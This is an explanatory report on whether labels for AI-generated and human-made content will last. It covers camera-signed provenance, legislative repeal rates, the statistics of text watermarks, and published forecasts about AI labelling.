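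Labels that mark work as human-made need a definition of "human", just as AI labels need a definition of "AI", and the definitions in use are generous. The Authors Guild allows spell-checking. The "Not By AI" badges, which a designer offers to websites, allow up to 10% of the content to come from AI. Readers who do not look up these limits may assume the labels are stricter than they are.

For photographs and video, some engineers and news organisations propose a version of the same idea that is easier to check, in which cameras authenticate real recordings at the moment of capture. The camera creates a Content Credential that records the time and the device, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key stored in its hardware. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the record came from such a camera and that nobody has altered the file since. Editing software can add its own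 signed entries, so a newspaper can show that it only cropped the picture.

In 2023 Leica sold the first camera that signs its pictures, and Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs every picture taken with its standard camera app. People have a reason to sign their pictures, because the mark makes their work more credible. Photojournalists, insurers and courts can ask for signed files, much as supermarkets ask suppliers for non-GM certificates. Signing avoids the main weakness of AI labels, which is that they depend on the cooperation of people who make fakes.

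Signing real photographs in the camera also has weaknesses. In September 2025, Nikon revoked all the certificates it had issued for its signing service after a photographer showed that the multiple-exposure mode of its Z6III camera could make it sign a picture it had not taken. Even a secure camera can photograph a fake image on a screen, and the signature would correctly record that a camera took the photograph. Platforms also strip or ignore the marks on real pictures, as they do with the marks on AI images.

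Signing could also harm people whose photographs are unsigned. Most of the world's photographs come from phones that cannot sign them, and a witness to police violence may want to remove the device details for safety. If viewers came to distrust every unsigned picture, they would dismiss much genuine evidence. As long as few cameras sign their pictures, viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing signature.

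The California amendment that delayed the AI Transparency Act also requires large platforms, from January 2027, to show users the provenance data they find in a file. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must give users the option to include such data in what they record. The law will therefore cover real pictures as well as AI-made ones.

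## How far the earlier cases carry over to AI

The history of older labels supports two opposite forecasts. AI labels could disappear once AI is ordinary, as most announcements of recorded music did, or they could last, because legislatures rarely repeal laws.

### The argument that AI labels will disappear

People who expect AI labels to disappear rely on three premises:

- A label informs users only while the feature it marks is exceptional.
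- AI will play a part in most content.
- Lawmakers and platforms drop labels that no longer inform anyone.

Tim Sweeney of Epic Games made much the same case against AI labels on computer games in a post of 26 November 2025, which TechSpot reprints.

A label such as "AI-generated" loses most of its use once nearly everything carries it. When 95% of items have the labelled feature, about three-quarters of what users could learn from a perfect label comes from the few unlabelled items, and users can trust a missing label only if nearly everyone who should disclose does so. AI labels are nowhere near covering 95% of items.

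A more detailed label can stay informative, as sponsorship notices do by naming the sponsor. Steam's form separates content developers made with AI beforehand from content a game generates during play, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Epic Games CEO says it's 'really irresponsible' of Steam*. If every game used AI and half generated content during play, a buyer would learn nothing from the word "AI" but would get one bit of information from a label stating which kind of use applied.

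If even spelling correction counts, AI will probably play a part in most content. But labelling rules often cover something much narrower. The share of documents written with some AI help could approach 100% while realistic videos of invented events, which Article 50's deepfake label covers, remain a small share of news videos. Sweeney made exceptions in the same post, accepting AI tags at art exhibitions, where authorship matters, and in marketplaces that license digital content, where buyers need to know who holds the rights.

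The weakest premise is that lawmakers and platforms drop labels that no longer inform people. The table shows what happened to earlier labels on common features.

| Label | How common the feature became | What happened to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sound on radio | Nearly all music | The FCC narrowed the rule and kept it |
| Paid search results | On many results pages | Still required, in a changing design |
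| Retouched photographs | Most advertising, probably | Still required, rarely applied |
| GM ingredients in American food | Most processed food | Still required, and due to cover more products in 2028 |
| Fiction notices on films | On nearly all films, true or not | Studios still add them |
| Altered films on television and video | Nearly all films, if cropping counts | Congress repealed the requirement |

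Only the film label was repealed. The repeal's sponsors complained that nobody could say what counted as a material alteration, which is partly a result of nearly every film being altered in some way, but they did not argue that the label had become uninformative. The other cases suggest that the outcome depends on how burdensome the label is. Radio stations pressed for exemptions because announcing every record took up airtime, while studios keep a line in the credits that costs them almost nothing, whether or not it informs anyone. On this evidence, AI labels are more likely to shrink in scope or become boilerplate than to disappear.

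Sweeney's later complaint, that Steam's label attracts a "hater community trying to kill the game", fits poorly with his first one. If the label drives buyers away, they are noticing and using it, so it still means something to them. It could lose that meaning once nearly all games carry it.

### The argument that AI labels will last

The opposite forecast is that AI labels will last, because laws now require them. Legislatures rarely repeal laws, and a label presumably lasts as long as the law that requires it.

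Repeals are rare. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) counted 89 major repeals by the US Congress between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. Ragusa reports in *Undoing Past Policies* that over a 60-year period, repeal bills were less likely to pass either chamber than bills that amended, renewed or funded existing laws or created new ones. He gives three reasons. A repeal can only restore the earlier situation, which leaves little room for trading votes. Groups that benefit from a law organise to defend it. And the party that passed the law does not want to give its rivals a victory.

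Congress repeals the most laws when the majority party is united and has recently regained power after a long time in the minority, according to *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), Ragusa and Birkhead's summary of their work. Tax laws and wartime laws are the most likely to be repealed. AI labelling is not yet identified with one American party, and Utah's House passed a chatbot bill almost unanimously, so partisan repeal seems a smaller danger for AI labels.

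LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010), also by Ragusa, shows the risk of repeal rising for about ten years after a major law passes and then falling steadily. Most AI labelling laws date from 2023 or later, so if they follow the same pattern, their risk will peak in the mid-2030s. Congress ended the film label and Vermont's GM label less than four years after they became law. But it has also ended older labels, dropping the warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after 23 years and country-of-origin labels on beef and pork after 13.

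These estimates count a law as repealed if Congress removes any one provision. Before the 2010 elections, Ragusa estimated a 52% chance that the next Congress would repeal some part of that year's health care act if Republicans won only the House. He put the act at about 1,300 provisions. If each faced the same independent risk, the chance of losing any particular one was about 1 in 1,800. A labelling duty inside a large law such as the EU's AI Act is therefore much less likely to be repealed than the law is to lose some provision, unless disclosers single the duty out.

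State referendums show a similar pattern. *How long do policy changes matter* traced more than 800 American policies that voters had passed or rejected by 2.5 percentage points or less since 1900. Policies that barely passed and policies that barely failed should be alike on average, so later differences between them show the effect of passing. After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop thinking about a policy once the vote is over. Policies that had attracted more news coverage were less likely to last, so AI labels may be less durable if they attract a lot of coverage. The rejected policies that were later adopted also suggest that abandoned proposals, such as the FCC's notice for political advertisements, could return.

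All of this evidence concerns whether a label stays in force, and the standard for that is lenient. Freitas-Groff counts a policy as in place if some version of it remains, so the radio rule would count as surviving even though it lost most of its scope.

Agencies change rules far more often than they abolish them. *Dynamic Rulemaking*, by Wagner, West and colleagues, followed 183 rules at three American agencies and found that 73% had been revised at least once, with 462 revisions in total. The FCC, which was responsible for both the radio announcements and the sponsorship notices, had revised 23 of the 41 rules studied, and nearly half of its revisions were substantial enough to appear as new final rules. Even a revision that looks trivial can matter. The American workplace safety agency once made a voluntary safety standard compulsory by correcting a "should" to a "shall".

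According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, regulated firms and other interest groups prompted many of these revisions, while Congress and the president seldom did. Only a third of the revisions went through formal public comment. The companies that must apply AI labels will probably influence the details more than users will, though the review notes that Wagner and colleagues did not generalise beyond the programmes they studied.

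A duty can also stay in force but lose its effect. After Republicans failed to repeal the health care act in 2017, Congress cut the penalty for not having insurance to $0. Israel's retouching law carries no penalties, and hardly any labels appear under it. Fung and colleagues recount that American companies have had to publish their finances since the 1930s but did not have to disclose their accounting policies until 1963, so investors could read the figures without knowing how a company had arrived at them.

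The rarity of repeal is therefore not evidence that disclosers will apply AI labels, that users will notice them, or that the labels will stay informative. It also doesn't apply to platform rules, which companies can rewrite whenever they like. Valve, for example, rewrote Steam's AI disclosure form after two years. Freitas-Groff guesses that corporate policies don't last as long as laws, though he is unsure.

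### What a handful of cases can show

Forecasters who use reference classes begin with how similar cases turned out, then adjust for what is special about the new one. This guards against treating every new technology as unique. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a related method in which experts list similar cases, rate how similar each is to the new one, and match each case's outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. An administrator then turns their answers into a forecast.

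Experts using the method correctly predicted the decisions in eight conflicts 46% of the time. Experts without it were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Those who could name at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. So analogies help, but even the best group was wrong four times in ten, and conflicts usually end much sooner than labelling laws.

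The record of earlier labels is also very small. The legal requirements in the table on recorded sound, paid search results, retouching and GM ingredients all covered features that were or became common, and all four were still in force in December 2026. If half of all such rules were eventually repealed, four in a row would still survive one time in 16. These cases therefore make frequent repeal less likely but cannot rule it out.

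Some cases are also easier to find. Rules that survived appear in current legal codes, and reporters covered prominent failures such as Vermont's, but a rule that lapsed quietly may have left almost no record. Suppose that 50 of 100 old labelling rules survived, and that historians know of 80% of the survivors and 20% of the rest. They would know of 40 survivors and 10 failures, and would conclude that 80% of rules last. Ragusa and Birkhead had a similar problem. No government publication lists repeals, so they had to search newspapers and histories, which are more likely to cover contentious repeals.

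The possible causes of success also occur together. The duty to disclose sponsorship had organised victims, a fairly clear test, a notice that named the payer, and licensed stations that regulators could threaten, and any of these might explain why it spread. Recorded music became normal as stations dismissed their musicians, so it is hard to say whether its label declined because it had lost its purpose or because it had lost its defenders. Comparing labels that share most of their circumstances, as these two did under the FCC, does more to identify causes than counting cases.

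Most of the cases are American, as is nearly all of the research on repeal. The EU's legislators can normally repeal a law only after the Commission proposes the repeal, and China's labelling measures come from government agencies. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in referendums outside the United States, but in much smaller samples.

### Where AI differs

AI use comes in degrees, as retouching does, whereas a radio station either played a record or did not. Every AI rule therefore needs a threshold, and disclosers will argue about it. This pushes lawmakers towards narrower rules and platforms towards vaguer wording, such as Meta's change from "Made with AI" to "AI info". Labels become less informative as a result, and the rules weaken if officials tire of setting the threshold, as the Librarian of Congress did with films.

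The duty to disclose AI use also falls on individuals, especially under platform rules and Chinese law. Influencers' poor record of disclosure suggests this will lower coverage. But individuals seldom hire lobbyists, so they threaten the rules less than the broadcasters and food companies did. China and India have made platforms check what people upload, which should raise coverage but also gives a few large firms a reason to seek changes to the rules.

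Software can add a label without anyone deciding to disclose. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure is becoming a brand trust decision* explains that Google's July 2026 update automatically discloses AI use in advertisements made with Google's own generative tools, but leaves advertisers who use other tools to disclose it themselves. None of the earlier labels worked this way. An announcer had to read out each notice, and a retoucher still has to admit to each edit. Automatic marking makes wide coverage of ordinary content much more likely, and it removes some of the burden that made firms fight earlier labels. It does little about people who choose a generator that adds no marks. It also encourages boilerplate, because software can add the same mark whether it removed a speck or invented a scene.

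Text is much harder to mark than pictures, because a program can hide a signal only in its choice of words. In one common method, a secret rule splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the generator favours one of the halves. Human writers would pick from the favoured half about 50% of the time. Suppose that marked text does so 70% of the time. A marked passage of n words then has 0.2n more favoured words than expected by chance. The standard deviation due to chance is 0.5√n, so the surplus is 0.4√n standard deviations. At 100 words that is 4, which unmarked text would reach about once in 30,000 passages. At 25 words it is only 2, which unmarked text would reach about once in 44. If someone replaces half of the words, the share falls to 60%, and a passage needs 400 words to reach 4 standard deviations.

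Marks that identify AI text fail on short posts and rewritten passages. This lowers coverage for text and gives lawmakers a reason to leave text out of labeling rules, as India and California have done. Software that detects AI text without a mark reduces the problem, but it only estimates whether AI wrote the text, and a regulator would prefer a record.

AI content crosses borders more easily than food or radio. Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, point out that a social media feed may mix labelled AI videos from countries with strict rules and unlabelled ones from countries without them. Viewers may then assume that only the labelled videos are AI-made. The unlabelled videos lower coverage and make a missing label a less reliable sign that a video isn't AI-made.

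Platforms' international reach also helps labels last. Irfan notes that platforms rarely build separate products for every jurisdiction, much as General Mills labelled nationwide because of Vermont. The main laws are also converging to some extent. According to Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026), California deliberately timed its law to match the EU's. A platform has little reason to remove its labelling system while any large market requires one. If four jurisdictions each had an independent 30% chance of dropping their rules within ten years, the chance of all four doing so would be about 0.8%. The real chance is higher because the same companies lobby everywhere, but labelling is still more likely to last than any one law.

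Victims of deepfakes, including actors, politicians and people whose faces appear in fake sexual images, may organise as songwriters did against payola. But many of them need the fakes removed more than labelled. As Lisinska and Castro observe, a fake made to humiliate someone can still do so with a correct label. India has cut platforms' deadline for taking down most harmful deepfakes to three hours, and the EU has banned some of the tools used to make them. Pressure from victims is therefore likely to strengthen labels in advertising and politics, where concealment hurts actors and rival candidates, and to lead to bans instead of labels where the content itself does the harm.

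### Published forecasts

Few of the published forecasts directly contradict each other, because they mostly concern different senses of lasting. Irfan, for example, expects people to stop noticing AI labels, not governments to abolish them. He blames repetition and designs that people with poor sight or screen readers cannot use. He also blames platforms that vary the wording and position of labels, which forces users to relearn what a label means. The history of search advertising supports his point about changing designs. Smashing Magazine reports research showing that a sparkle symbol alone does not convey to users that AI made something.

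Irfan thinks regulators can prevent this decline. He wants them to standardise where a label appears and what happens to it when someone taps it or shares the post. He also wants independent tests of how many users can explain the label in plain language, repeated whenever a platform redesigns its feed. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, similarly advised the EU's AI Office on how to inform users without overwhelming them. No earlier label in this history had to pass regular comprehension tests to count as compliant, so there is little evidence on whether Irfan's remedy would work for long.

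Lisinska and Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation think tank, argue that mandatory AI labels will fail because people can remove the marks or use generators that don't add them. They prefer voluntary, signed provenance records on all content, whether made by humans or AI. Their main reason is that removing an AI label from a harmful fake may deceive people, while removing a provenance record from a genuine picture only leaves it without proof of origin. The audits of AI labels support their prediction about evasion, but governments in Asia, Europe and North America adopted mandates anyway.

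They would keep one compulsory notice, for political campaigns that knowingly distribute materially deceptive media, whether or not AI made it. This rule avoids the question of how much AI use should require a label, and the label would stay informative even if every campaign used AI, because it would mark deception. But the rule would face the constitutional objections that defeated California's election laws.

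By 2024 the Mozilla Foundation had already judged visible labels a poor fit for the harms they were meant to address. Defenders of labels mostly rely on the user's right to know. Techdirt's *No, Tim Sweeney, Valve Isn't 'Irresponsible' For Having An AI Disclosure Tag* argues that customers are supposed to make informed decisions and that Steam is helping them do it. That is a good reason to have a label, but not evidence that Valve will keep it.

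An essay in TIME on the Nutrition Facts panel warns that such labels may forestall more serious regulation, which could be one reason they last. The FDA at first resisted nutrition labels, but the panel later became the usual model for consumer disclosure, and by 2024 American internet providers had to publish "Broadband Facts". If the essay is right, AI companies could come to defend labels as a less burdensome alternative to bans, as film studios used their formatting notice to hold off a stricter law.

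Questions on forecasting markets and tournaments have mainly been about whether labels would be introduced. In Manifold's *Will the US government adopt a mandatory labeling system for AI-generated content*, traders put the chance of adoption by 2025 at 25%, and a related question on social media stood at 40%. In February 2026, Irfan wrote that the United States still had no single federal disclosure rule for AI content in media and advertising. In April, traders in Manifold's *Will AI-generated content be banned or clearly labeled* put the chance that a major platform will enforce a mandatory visible label or a ban by the end of 2026 at 96%, but only a few people had traded, with a few hundred units of play money. The question also resolves "no" if platforms rarely enforce their labels, so the outcome may depend on how its creator interprets the audits.

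Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* recounts that leading AI companies promised the White House in 2023 to develop ways for users to know when content is AI-generated. In *Will these AI labs launch a mechanism to enable users to understand*, Metaculus asked whether five of them would launch a tool for identifying their own output before July 2024. The answer for all five was no. Two years later, the EU made machine-readable marks compulsory, and four of the five, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed its labelling code. The voluntary promises were a poor guide to the timing, though these four did eventually accept the marks under legal pressure.

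The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Before 1 June 2024, will Facebook, WhatsApp, Messenger, or Twitter announce* (2023) also asked about new labels, in this case for AI-written posts. None of these questions covers whether an existing label will still be in force after ten years, how many disclosers will apply it, or whether users will learn anything from it.
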